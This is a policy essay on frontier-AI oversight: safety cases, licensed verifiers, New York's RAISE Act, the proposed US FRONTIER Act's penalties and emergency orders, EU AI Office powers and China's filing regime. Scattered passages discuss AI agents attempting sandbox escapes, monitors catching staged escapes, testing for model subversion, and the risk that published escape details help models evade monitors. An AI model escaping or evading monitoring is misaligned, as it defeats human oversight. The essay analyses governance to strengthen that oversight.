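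This arrangement depends on employees being free to object. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside experts. Accounts of the dismissals differ, and the letter gives only one side. But a colleague who fears for her job will probably write a milder dissent report, and nobody outside the company could tell.

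### Should the office do the judging?

The filing office is the obvious candidate to judge safety cases from outside. It seems fairly independent, since it doesn't compete for developers' business. New York's large developers pay for DIGIT, but they can't take their money to a more lenient office. Political pressure is a bigger concern, because officials answer to a governor or a president who may want the industry to grow or to punish a particular company.

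Competence is the more serious problem. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay by a former White House AI policy staffer, doubted that the federal government could soon produce a good safety standard. He knew of nobody in the administration with experience of frontier AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body with the most relevant expertise, had hired a director from the industry, whom senior officials fired within days. Much of its staff had reportedly been ordered to stop work. He also argued that the administration didn't know which safety practices would satisfy it, so developers could hardly know either.

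The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) nevertheless wants the government to do the judging. In August 2026, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposed binding federal standards for every covered developer's framework. A developer would be covered if it had started a run of at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year.

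The frameworks would have to address five kinds of risk: biological, nuclear and similar weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and models acting outside human control. For each, the developer would have to explain how it tests for the risk and why those tests are sufficient. Having to justify the tests would bring a framework somewhat closer to a safety case. The regulator would update the standards regularly, drawing on developers' practices, CAISI's analysis and independent research. It could change the technical requirements, but not in a way that lowered the safety margin.

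ARI distinguishes between compliance, which is whether a developer follows its framework, and adequacy, which is whether the framework is good enough. ARI would let accredited private firms take over some of the compliance work once enough capable firms exist, but would never delegate judgements of adequacy. This seems right, because judging adequacy means deciding how much danger is tolerable, and elected governments normally make that decision.

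Government teams would test the models themselves, while another team would continuously examine each developer's practices, much as Federal Reserve supervisors do at the largest banks. Testing and examination complement each other. Testers might find that a model has passed a danger threshold and the developer has done nothing, and examiners might find that the developer never ran the tests it promised.

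ARI expects that as the number of developers and models grows, the government will have the expertise it needs but too few examiners. That is optimistic given Hyperdimensional's description of the current staff, but ARI's plan assumes dedicated funding and special authority to hire and pay specialists. Without those, an office that had to judge whether safety cases were adequate might accept whatever the developers' experts told it, or reject everything to be safe.

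A state has even fewer specialists to draw on, but universities might help. A new AI research centre at Binghamton University is due to help New York review frameworks. According to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026), donors led by the alumnus Tom Secunda gave $30 million towards it and the state added $25 million. With that backing, the centre need not depend on AI companies for money, though it would have to avoid doing so as it grew.

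Academics could tell DIGIT whether a framework is vague or leaves out an obvious risk. They would find it harder to judge a safety case for a model they can't test, and New York's law gives them no access to unreleased models. They also couldn't make DIGIT act on their advice, or give it powers the legislature hasn't granted.

### Licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would give much of the judging to independent verification organizations (IVOs), an approach close to the "regulatory markets" that Hadfield recommended to the Canadian committee. A very large frontier developer, which the bill defines as one with revenue above $5 billion, would need a licensed IVO to assess whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. Unlike a compliance auditor, the IVO would judge the substance of these measures, and its assessment would cover internal use as well as released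 models.

Each assessment would follow a fixed timetable:

- on day 0, the IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't soften it first;
- by day 14, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do about the recommended corrections;
- within seven more days, the IVO gives the developer its opinion on whether those actions are adequate;
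- by day 30, the developer sends the Under Secretary its own report, including that opinion.

The IVO would report at least every six months, and within seven days if it concluded that an earlier finding of acceptable safety no longer held. It would also have to refer imminent catastrophic risks to the Secretary of Commerce. But section 5 doesn't expressly require the developer to make the recommended corrections. The Under Secretary's regulations must cover the circumstances "mandating corrective action or loss of license", which might let her require those corrections.

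The IVO would apply a permissive test. Under the bill, risk mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people carries 100 expected deaths. If the developer can show that the model's medical discoveries should save 1,000 lives, the model seems to pass, even if a cheap extra filter would halve the danger. British offshore operators must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and under that rule the developer would have to add the filter.

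An IVO also probably would not apply this test well. A firm that knows how to probe a sandbox has no special ability to forecast medical discoveries, and the developer would have a strong incentive to supply generous forecasts. It also seems strange to let a contractor weigh one group's benefits against another group's risk of death.

Under the bill, an applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and the Under Secretary must write rules on conflicts of interest and IVOs' funding sources. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs are independent. But the developer would choose the IVO and presumably pay it, so a strict IVO could lose clients to a lenient one.

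The threat of losing its licence would push the IVO the other way. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models that the firm verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless the firm had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored. That gives an IVO a good reason to report bad news, though it might also recommend dozens of minor corrections to protect itself. Lawsuits would add little pressure, since the bill makes IVOs immune from nearly all claims over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries that result from wilful misconduct. (The sponsors may have feared that nobody would take on the work otherwise.)

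The government would still need experts if it used IVOs. Before licensing a firm, the Under Secretary would have to find that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation. She could form expert panels to advise her, but somebody in the office would still have to understand the methods. The duty to hire an IVO could also be delayed, because developers would have a year to comply after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO with room for a client. If no firm qualified, the duty would never begin. ARI sees no healthy market for such firms today.

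OpenAI's recent agreements with outside assessors give some idea of what private verification might look like. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes agreements that OpenAI signed on November 16, 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo would have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, testing four claims:

- training did not encourage the model to subvert its developer's intentions;
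- strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion;
- models have not attempted subversion during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind any subversion.

These would fit easily into a safety case, and Apollo is clearly more qualified to test them than most government offices. The terms of access are less satisfactory. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but it can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo is allowed to tell readers how these limits affect its conclusions. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors, but concluded that the arrangement fell short of Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

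An IVO would have a stronger legal position. The developer would have to give it timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and the IVO would have to report any material limits on what it could see. The Under Secretary could read the full report and review redactions in the public version. But the IVOs would probably hire from the same small pool of specialists as OpenAI's assessors. If four organisations can each spare only a few people for one developer, there may not be enough specialists to assess the other developers.

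Annual compliance audits would be easier to staff. Illinois's SB 315 takes this lighter approach, and the FRONTIER Act applies a version of it to all the large frontier developers it covers. Under the federal bill, an outside auditor with experience in frontier safety would check whether the developer had followed its framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The developer would then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

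Such an audit would catch a developer that promised 3,000 test tasks and ran 300, but not one that promised only 300 and ran them all. Since developers write their own frameworks, a law that enforces those frameworks without setting a standard gives developers a reason to promise less. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements might limit this, but New York's statute specifies only which subjects a framework must cover, not how strict it must be.

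### Could the public judge instead?

Publishing safety cases would let anyone criticise them, including academics, rival developers, insurers, journalists and former employees. No company can choose all of these critics or silence them by ending a contract, and some are as competent as any official.

An outside critic who sees only a published document can still make useful suggestions that the developer could act on. In his comments on OpenAI's guidelines, thezvi noticed that they didn't appear to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, and argued that they should, even if a safeguard blocked the attempt or the model abandoned it. He also wanted board members and technical staff to have vetoes, so that a run didn't depend on one level of management.

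The public can't check evidence it doesn't have, though. An outsider can question whether a monitor caught 96 of 100 staged escapes, but can't rerun the test. Publishing the details of the escapes might teach other people, or later models, how to get past the monitor. New York exempts the summaries of internal-use risk from its public-records law, so outsiders know least about the models that only employees can use. Public criticism also isn't binding, so a developer can carry on training after a devastating review of its safety case.

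Still, a developer could often publish its claim, the outline of its argument and its assumptions while keeping the evidence confidential. In the coding-agent example, the developer could disclose its assumption that the sandbox and the monitor fail independently without helping a thief or a competitor. An outside engineer could immediately challenge that assumption, and an official with access to the evidence could then ask the developer to test it.

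## What can an office do about a filing that is late, false or alarming?

An official can ask a developer to test an assumption, but the developer may ignore the request, send false results, or send true results showing that the model is dangerous. In New York, DIGIT can fine a company that fails to register, but it must leave most other violations to the state's attorney general. The RAISE Act does not clearly give anyone the power to stop a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act would give that power to the Secretary of Commerce. The European Commission already has a version of this power, which it exercises through the AI Office.

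### Late or missing filings

A large frontier developer that doesn't register in New York risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. Under section 1428 in the New York State Senate's text, DIGIT can impose the penalty itself after giving the company notice and a hearing. The FRONTIER Act's penalty would be $10,000 a day, but the Under Secretary could not impose it. Either the US Attorney General or a state attorney general who has opted in to receive the federal reports would have to sue for it.

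A company that stayed unregistered for a full year would owe:

- in New York, 365 × $1,000 = $365,000;
- under the FRONTIER Act, 365 × $10,000 = $3.65 million.

A company at New York's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $57,000 an hour, so a year's default would cost it less than six and a half hours of revenue. The federal penalty of $3.65 million could hurt a smaller company more, since a developer that only just passes the bill's revenue test averages about $17 million a year over three years, and the penalty is more than a fifth of that. But the developer must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI in those three years, so it could probably pay.

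A developer that stays off New York's register doesn't avoid its share of the costs, because DIGIT can levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed" on top of the daily penalty. Without that clause, a developer whose share was around $1.3 million (the rough estimate above) would save almost a million dollars a year by paying only the daily penalty. A developer that registers but pays its share late seems to owe nothing extra, which is a small oversight.

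The ban on working with frontier models while unregistered may be a stronger incentive, since it would probably worry customers and investors more than $1,000 a day would. It is unclear how the state would enforce the ban. Infobae reports that New York can act against companies that don't register, but that a spokeswoman gave no details. The FRONTIER Act is more explicit, because it lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction to ensure compliance. A judge could presumably order an unregistered company to stop training until it files.

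New York's larger penalties come from section 1427, which appears online as the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026). The attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on how serious it is. She can do this if the developer:

- fails to publish or transmit a "compliant document" that the act requires;
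- breaks the rule against false statements;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to follow its own frontier AI framework.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation on similar grounds. In both states only the attorney general can bring these cases, so someone injured by a model can't sue under either act, though other laws may help.

The federal bill's general penalty is also up to $1 million per violation, but each day counts as a separate violation, and the penalty applies to all frontier developers, not just large ones. Suppose a large developer reports an incident 30 days late. New York could seek at most $1 million if this was the developer's first violation, while the federal maximum would be $30 million. Once a developer has missed New York's deadline, waiting another week might not increase its penalty, unless the court considers a longer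 delay a more serious violation.

The bill's two penalties also overlap. The general penalty applies to any violation of "this section", which includes the registration duty in section 4. Taken literally, this wording means an unregistered developer could owe up to $365 million a year instead of $3.65 million. Courts usually prefer the more specific rule, so the lower figure is probably right, but the sponsors could easily clarify this.

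### False filings

The developer in the earlier example wants to use a coding agent on its own network and reports that the agent made no escape attempts in 3,000 test tasks. The report could mislead in at least three ways. The developer might have run only 300 tasks and lied about it. An engineer might have misread a log that recorded two attempts. Or the developer might claim that an accurate figure proves the agent will never try to escape.

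Section 1421, in the New York State Senate's text, bars a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bars a large frontier developer from making such statements about whether it follows its framework. The rule isn't limited to filings, so it could apply to a blog post or an executive's interview.

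It exempts a developer's statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The misread log was an honest mistake, and the exemption would probably apply if a second engineer had checked the figure in the usual way. If nobody checked a number on which the whole decision depended, a court might find that the developer was honest but unreasonable.

According to the law firm Jones Walker, an earlier version of the act prohibited developers only from "knowingly" making false or misleading statements in documents produced under the act. The attorney general would have had to prove what the company knew, which is difficult when several teams contribute to one report. The final version is better in this respect, but its penalties for false statements apply only to large frontier developers, even though the rule also covers smaller ones.

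The FRONTIER Act's rule still has the weakness that New York removed. In the U.S. House of Representatives' text, it covers only transparency reports, not incident reports, quarterly summaries or frameworks, and it prohibits only statements that the developer knows to be inaccurate or to create a false impression. It has the same good-faith exemption, which adds little here, since a developer can hardly deceive people knowingly and in good faith.

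Other laws partly fill the gap. Knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to a federal agency is already a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and this would probably cover lies in reports to the Under Secretary. The bill also penalises very large developers for material misrepresentations or omissions in their reports on an IVO's assessment. The federal penalty for a false disclosure statement would be $10,000 a day, the same as for not filing. New York charges $1,000 for each day that a developer "fails to correct" false information, so a developer that fixes a wrong address immediately may owe nothing.

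The filing that draws an exaggerated conclusion from an accurate figure is the hardest to deal with, because a court might need a statistician to explain why the claim is misleading. If the developer had written only that the results were "encouraging", the false-statement rule would be of little use.

#### Who decides whether a document is "compliant"?

The attorney general could instead argue that a weak document isn't "compliant". The act doesn't define the word, and DIGIT has no express power to reject a framework or send it back for improvement. The attorney general has to allege that the document falls short, and a court decides.

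A violation is easy to establish if a framework omits one of the ten required subjects. It's much harder if the framework covers the theft of model weights in one sentence that promises "industry-leading security". The judge would then have to decide how much detail the law requires, probably after hearing experts from both sides. So New York has a form of substantive review, but a judge carries it out, and only for the developers that the attorney general chooses to sue.

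A court is more neutral than an office that answers to the governor, and the developer gets a full chance to defend itself. But a lawsuit could take a year or more, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Because the penalty for a first violation is capped at $1 million, the attorney general may also prefer to assign her lawyers to other cases. DIGIT could simplify these cases by issuing rules that specify what each part of a framework must contain. The court would then only have to compare the framework with the rule.

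#### How would anyone find out?

An official who has only the developer's report can't tell whether the developer ran 300 tests or 3,000. An employee who was there is probably the best witness. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* describes an alert from New York's attorney general, Letitia James, that encourages people with knowledge of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to complain through a confidential portal. Such complaints could help the state more than any extra question on DIGIT's forms.

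The new research centre at Binghamton University could check some claims about released models. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, more than 80 New York scientists will contribute, using computers from the state's Empire AI partnership. If a developer claims that its public chatbot refuses to help with nerve agents, the scientists can ask the chatbot for that help and see whether it refuses. But the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget, so it couldn't check the tests of the internal coding agent.

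### Alarming filings

Suppose a developer reports in its quarterly summary that a model its engineers use internally can break into the control software of power stations, and that the company isn't sure its monitoring would catch an attempt. If the summary is truthful and on time, there may be nothing to penalise.

DIGIT can pass the summary to other government bodies. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) lists factors to consider, including the incident's severity, whether the risk is continuing and whether agencies need to coordinate. DIGIT could alert the FBI or the state's homeland security division. The section doesn't expressly let it send the summary to a privately owned power company, though one of those agencies could presumably warn the company.

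DIGIT could also make rules, for instance requiring developers to share their plans and protocols, an option listed in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026). Such a rule might improve the next summary, but rulemaking usually takes months, and a power to require more information is a weak basis for ordering a developer to switch off a model.

The attorney general could sue if the developer had broken its own framework, for instance by using such a model without reliable monitoring after promising not to. If the framework contained no such promise, she would have no obvious case under the act.

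California's office is in much the same position. It can share an alarming report, and it has more experience than a financial regulator in coordinating police, utilities and hospitals, but SB 53 doesn't let it restrict a model. New York may go further, as the governor said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", according to Spangler (2026), *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

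#### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the federal bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This would apply to the power-station model even if only employees used it. The Secretary could stop the model altogether, or allow its use only with certain safeguards or by certain people.

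The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but if the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary can act immediately and explain why in writing. A final order requires a written finding with the facts and main reasons. If the Secretary has published relevant technical methods, staff must apply them to the model before the finding.

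If everyone took as long as the bill allows, an order would run as follows:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for an expedited hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 44 | Last full day to replace the provisional order with a final one |
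| 45 | The provisional order lapses if the Secretary has not replaced it |
| 134 | A final order from day 44 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

If the Secretary decides earlier, the provisional order lapses seven days after the decision, so a developer that applies quickly can shorten the process. The Secretary can renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

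At the hearing, the Secretary has the burden of proof and must show the developer all the information behind the order. But the Secretary needs only "adequate evidence" to support the order. The bill doesn't define this phrase, but federal contracting rules use it for suspending contractors and define it as information sufficient to support a reasonable belief, which is a fairly low standard. The Secretary also decides the outcome, although an officer the Secretary chooses may conduct the hearing.

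Until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to it. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Suing wouldn't automatically suspend the order. A developer could therefore lose the use of its best model for more than six weeks because of a preliminary judgement that turned out to be wrong. That would be a real harm, but if a court case had to finish before an order took effect, the order would come too late in an emergency.

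The definition of the danger is a bigger problem. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Read literally, this would let the Secretary act on a present risk of a disaster that might happen in five years. Many very capable models could meet that test. Courts would probably give the word "imminent" some weight, but the bill would be safer if it said that the disaster itself has to be close.

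A Secretary might be tempted to use such a broad power to punish a company that had annoyed the administration. The bill has some protections against this. The Secretary must send every order to congressional committees within three days and publish final orders, with redactions if necessary. The Secretary could issue a second provisional order over similar conduct only if the facts were materially different. The Secretary must also lift an order once the developer meets the order's conditions.

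Disobeying an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation for each day, and anyone who wilfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on the model's outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid it by fine-tuning the model and renaming it.

Section 8 would also take power away from the rest of the federal government. It would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If a Secretary refused to act, no other department could issue an order on that ground.

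#### Who would tell the Secretary?

The Under Secretary must review developers' reports, so she would probably be the first official to read about the power-station model. She can't issue the order herself. The Secretary must consult her but doesn't need her agreement. The bill doesn't require her to tell the Secretary about an alarming report, although any competent official would.

Only an IVO would have such a duty. If it determined that a model's safeguards were inadequate in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. But only very large frontier developers would have to hire IVOs. A laboratory with $4 billion in revenue and $9 billion in AI spending over three years wouldn't need one, however dangerous its models were, and its annual compliance auditor would have no duty to refer an emergency.

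There would also be a gap at the start. The Secretary could issue emergency orders as soon as the bill became law, but the first developers would have a year to hire an IVO after one became available. Congress could close both gaps by requiring the Under Secretary to refer, within the same 72-hour limit, any report that suggests an imminent catastrophic risk. This would add almost no work, since she already has to review the reports.

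#### The European powers

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can start by requesting information under Article 91. If the answers aren't enough to assess compliance, or there is a systemic risk to investigate, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code.

Article 93 allows the Commission to request that the provider comply with the act, reduce a serious risk found in the evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. These powers put the EU on step 5 of the ladder. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make binding any commitments the provider offers.

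The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The grounds are breaking the rules for general-purpose models, ignoring a request, blocking an evaluation, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. Negligence is enough, so the AI Office wouldn't have to prove that the developer of the coding agent knew its 3,000 tests were really 300.

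The EU also has a wider route for warnings than the FRONTIER Act. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The panel isn't required to send alerts, but it can send them regardless of a company's revenue.

These powers are less useful against a model that the developer hasn't released. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a product from the European market, but that order wouldn't affect an internal model running in California. If the power-station model were an internal model in California, section 8 of the US bill would be the better tool.

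The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models only since August 2, 2026, so any record of their use covers about four months, which is too short to show much. A single case could take longer than that if the AI Office asked for documents, tested the model and then negotiated with the provider. Early requests might also stay confidential.

### Do the offices have the staff and money?

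The FRONTIER Act's sponsors considered a much better-resourced office in June 2026. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a discussion draft that would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. The draft would also have let CAISI charge fees to IVOs and large frontier developers, and pay technical experts above the normal federal scale.

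The FRONTIER Act gives much of the same work to the new Under Secretary but authorises no money for her and has no special hiring rules. It lets her collect fees only for running the register, and the fees from perhaps a dozen companies might pay for one or two clerks. She would have only 180 days to set up incident reporting and write the rules on frameworks, IVOs and significant changes to a model or framework.

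The difference is somewhat smaller than it looks, because an authorisation lets Congress spend money but doesn't provide any, so CAISI might have received less than $100 million. Congress could also fund the Under Secretary through the Commerce Department's ordinary budget. But without special pay, she would have to recruit from companies that can offer several times a federal salary. Any bill that requires an official to judge emergencies should restore the June draft's hiring rules.

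Her post appears in a single line of the definitions, which says the Secretary of Commerce appoints her. The president nominates the department's other under secretaries, and the Senate confirms them. Appointment by the Secretary is quicker, but senators wouldn't get to question her about her expertise. The Secretary could presumably dismiss her just as quickly, as officials recently did with CAISI's director.

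New York is slightly further along. On September 21, 2026, the governor announced that Marc Gilman would be deputy director for the RAISE Act and DIGIT's first full-time employee. That was 50 days before the portal opened and 102 days before the law takes effect. WRFA reported that staff from elsewhere in the Department of Financial Services with expertise in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and that more full-time employees were due in the following weeks and months.

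DIGIT's funding is more secure than the Under Secretary's because developers have to cover all its direct and indirect costs. The $10.4 million in the state budget would pay for about fifty people at $200,000 each, including overheads, if the office had no other expenses. That is probably enough to read a few dozen filings a year carefully, but it wouldn't cover much model testing as well. DIGIT also benefits from being part of a department that, as Jones Walker notes, has a reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement.

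New York's attorney general is also still building her team. On November 17, 2026, she announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) says the unit will also provide technical expertise for investigations across her office. The unit was still hiring lawyers ten days later, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). It must also enforce laws on chatbots, data security and intimate images, so frontier developers will get only part of its attention.

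California's incident desk belongs to an established emergency agency whose director the governor appoints. SB 53 doesn't charge developers for the desk, so it has to compete with wildfire and earthquake work for the agency's money. This arrangement may be adequate for an office that receives a few reports a year and can't issue orders.

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission's civil service, is the largest of these offices. The Commission said in 2025 that the office employed more than 125 people, but many work on other matters, such as research funding and encouraging businesses to use AI. Far fewer can evaluate a frontier model, and they have to cover every general-purpose model on the EU market.

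### How safely can an office store what it receives?

An office that collects sensitive filings becomes a target for theft. An incident report may explain how a model got past its monitor, and an unredacted framework may describe how a developer protects its weights. Anyone who broke in could learn about the weaknesses of several laboratories at once.

In January 2024, hackers got into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used to collect vulnerability assessments, security plans and other information from high-risk chemical facilities. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken any data, but warned the facilities that the hackers might have had access to it. A new AI office shouldn't assume that it will protect its filings better than CISA, whose main job is cybersecurity.

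New York requires DIGIT to take "all reasonable precautions" so that only authorised staff can see reports about internal use. The reporting section has no equivalent rule for incident reports, but DIGIT should protect them in the same way.

The FRONTIER Act's need-to-know rule covers both kinds of report, but not the unredacted copies of frameworks and transparency reports, which developers submit under a different subsection. Those copies contain the passages that developers removed from the public versions to protect their security and trade secrets. Federal employees can already face prosecution for leaking trade secrets, but the law against leaking doesn't require the office to keep hackers out.

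Sharing reports increases the risk. If all fifty state attorneys general opted in, copies of an incident report could sit on at least 51 separate systems, some much less secure than others. The bill allows but doesn't require the Under Secretary to write rules for secure transmission, which wouldn't protect the copies once they arrived. She could instead let state officials read the most sensitive reports on a federal system without downloading them.

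Some evidence can stay with the developer. The bill allows developers to require their compliance auditors to read sensitive material on the premises, and to restrict copying and note-taking. Officials who need to see the details of a security flaw could do so under the same conditions and store only a short record of what they checked and concluded. The developer would have to preserve the original, because the office might need it later to prove that a filing was false.

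## When does a filing requirement become a licence?

Fines and emergency orders apply to developers that have already started, whereas a licence requirement makes the activity illegal until the office approves it. The easiest way to tell a licence from a filing is to ask what happens if the office does nothing after a developer submits its papers. Under New York's registration rule, the developer can start training the day it files. Under other laws, it must wait, perhaps for 90 days, and can then start unless someone has objected. If it needs a licence, it cannot start for as long as the office does nothing.

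Legally, a filing requirement becomes a licence when the office's silence counts as refusal. An office can also turn one into a licence without any change in the law. Many filing laws make an activity unlawful unless the filer has a receipt, such as a registration number. The receipt is a formality if the office must issue it to anyone whose papers are complete, but it is effectively a permit if officials can delay, keep asking for more papers or withhold the number without giving a reason. Even a filer whose papers were complete can't legally go ahead while it disputes the decision or delay.

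The older filing laws guard against wrongful refusals by letting a court order the registrar to file a company's papers, or by giving effect to most security-interest records despite the refusal. New York's section 1428 has no provision on DIGIT accepting or refusing a disclosure statement, so it's unclear whether a developer would be breaking the law if the portal rejected its statement over a disputed answer. A clause treating a complete statement as filed when DIGIT receives it would settle this.

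### China's filing of generative AI services

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 17 requires a provider whose service can influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm under earlier rules for recommendation algorithms, as the lawyers Xie and Zhao (2023) explain in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*. The Measures cover only services for the public in mainland China. According to Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗*, a legal commentary, a company whose chatbot answers only its own staff generally doesn't have to file. China's system therefore gives the government no notice of a training run or of a model that only employees use.

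On paper, the algorithm filing is only a completeness check. The earlier rules give a provider ten working days to file after it launches the service. The office must issue a filing number within 30 working days if the documents are complete, and give its reasons if they aren't.

Regulators have since built a stricter procedure alongside this one. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026) describes a de facto dual system, with one filing for algorithms and another for large models. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) write in *Cybersecurity 2026* that the algorithm filing goes to the national office, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and the generative AI filing to its provincial counterpart. Lawyers who handle these filings generally say that provincial officials examine the application first, and the CAC then reviews it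 before adding the service to the national list.

A lighter procedure, confusingly called registration, also exists. If a company builds an app on a model that somebody else has already filed, it only has to register the app with the local office. According to Mondaq, a company needs the full filing if it trains its own model or offers the public an open-source model that nobody has filed. Heavy fine-tuning of a filed model may also require a full filing, but no published rule specifies how much fine-tuning would trigger one.

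#### What the security assessment tests

A 2025 national standard now works as the de facto benchmark for filing a large model, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers*. It grew out of a technical document from February 2024, which set these minimum tests:

| What the provider tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
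| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about the listed risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions on sensitive subjects that it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The provider draws the 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, covering 31 risks. The risks include inciting subversion of the state, discrimination, copyright infringement and inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine. The last test stops a provider from passing the others with a model that refuses to discuss Chinese history or politics at all.

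A clerk could check the sample sizes and percentages in China's tests, but someone has to decide which answers are acceptable, and for many questions that is a political judgement. The pass marks would also be far too low for a catastrophic risk. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, which might be tolerable for politically awkward answers but not for working instructions for a nerve agent. The tests mainly cover content the state wants to suppress, so China's experience is better evidence of how an approval system works than of whether one prevents disasters.

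#### Does filing work as approval?

ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* quotes two scholars who disagree. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, relayed lawyers' observation that many AI firms only had to register their security assessments with local offices and did not need a licence before launching. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that in practice regulators had begun to treat registration more like licensing. Zhang's account is closer to the text of the rules, but most of the other evidence supports Sheehan.

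Officials read the provider's test results. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they were also questioning the models, often about politically sensitive subjects. One employee said their company failed the first time without a clear explanation, asked other companies what to change, and passed on its second attempt after months. Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot opened to the general public in 2023 only after a filing application and government approval, according to *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024).

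Apple waited longer, about a year and a half. Reuters' *Apple Intelligence AI service cleared for use on iPhones in China* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the CAC had "registered" Apple's package of AI features. Sostav's *Apple получила разрешение на запуск Apple Intelligence на iPhone в Китае*, a Russian account that draws on Reuters, adds that Apple began submitting parts of the system in early 2025 and that China suspended its review that June. Apple is an unusual applicant because it is a foreign company and the US and China were in a trade dispute at the time, so the delay may have had nothing to do with the quality of its filing. But whatever the reason, an office that could only check whether a filing was complete would have found it hard to hold up the product for so long.

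App stores also make the filing number hard to do without. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers* reports that some of them, on regulators' instructions, have removed apps that don't comply and now ask for an algorithm registration number before listing new ones. A provider still waiting for its number can't list a new app in those stores, even if its filing was complete. The CAC has also made failure to file an enforcement priority. Mondaq reports that a campaign launched in April 2026 dealt with more than 14,000 AI products in its first phase, although that figure covers every kind of violation.

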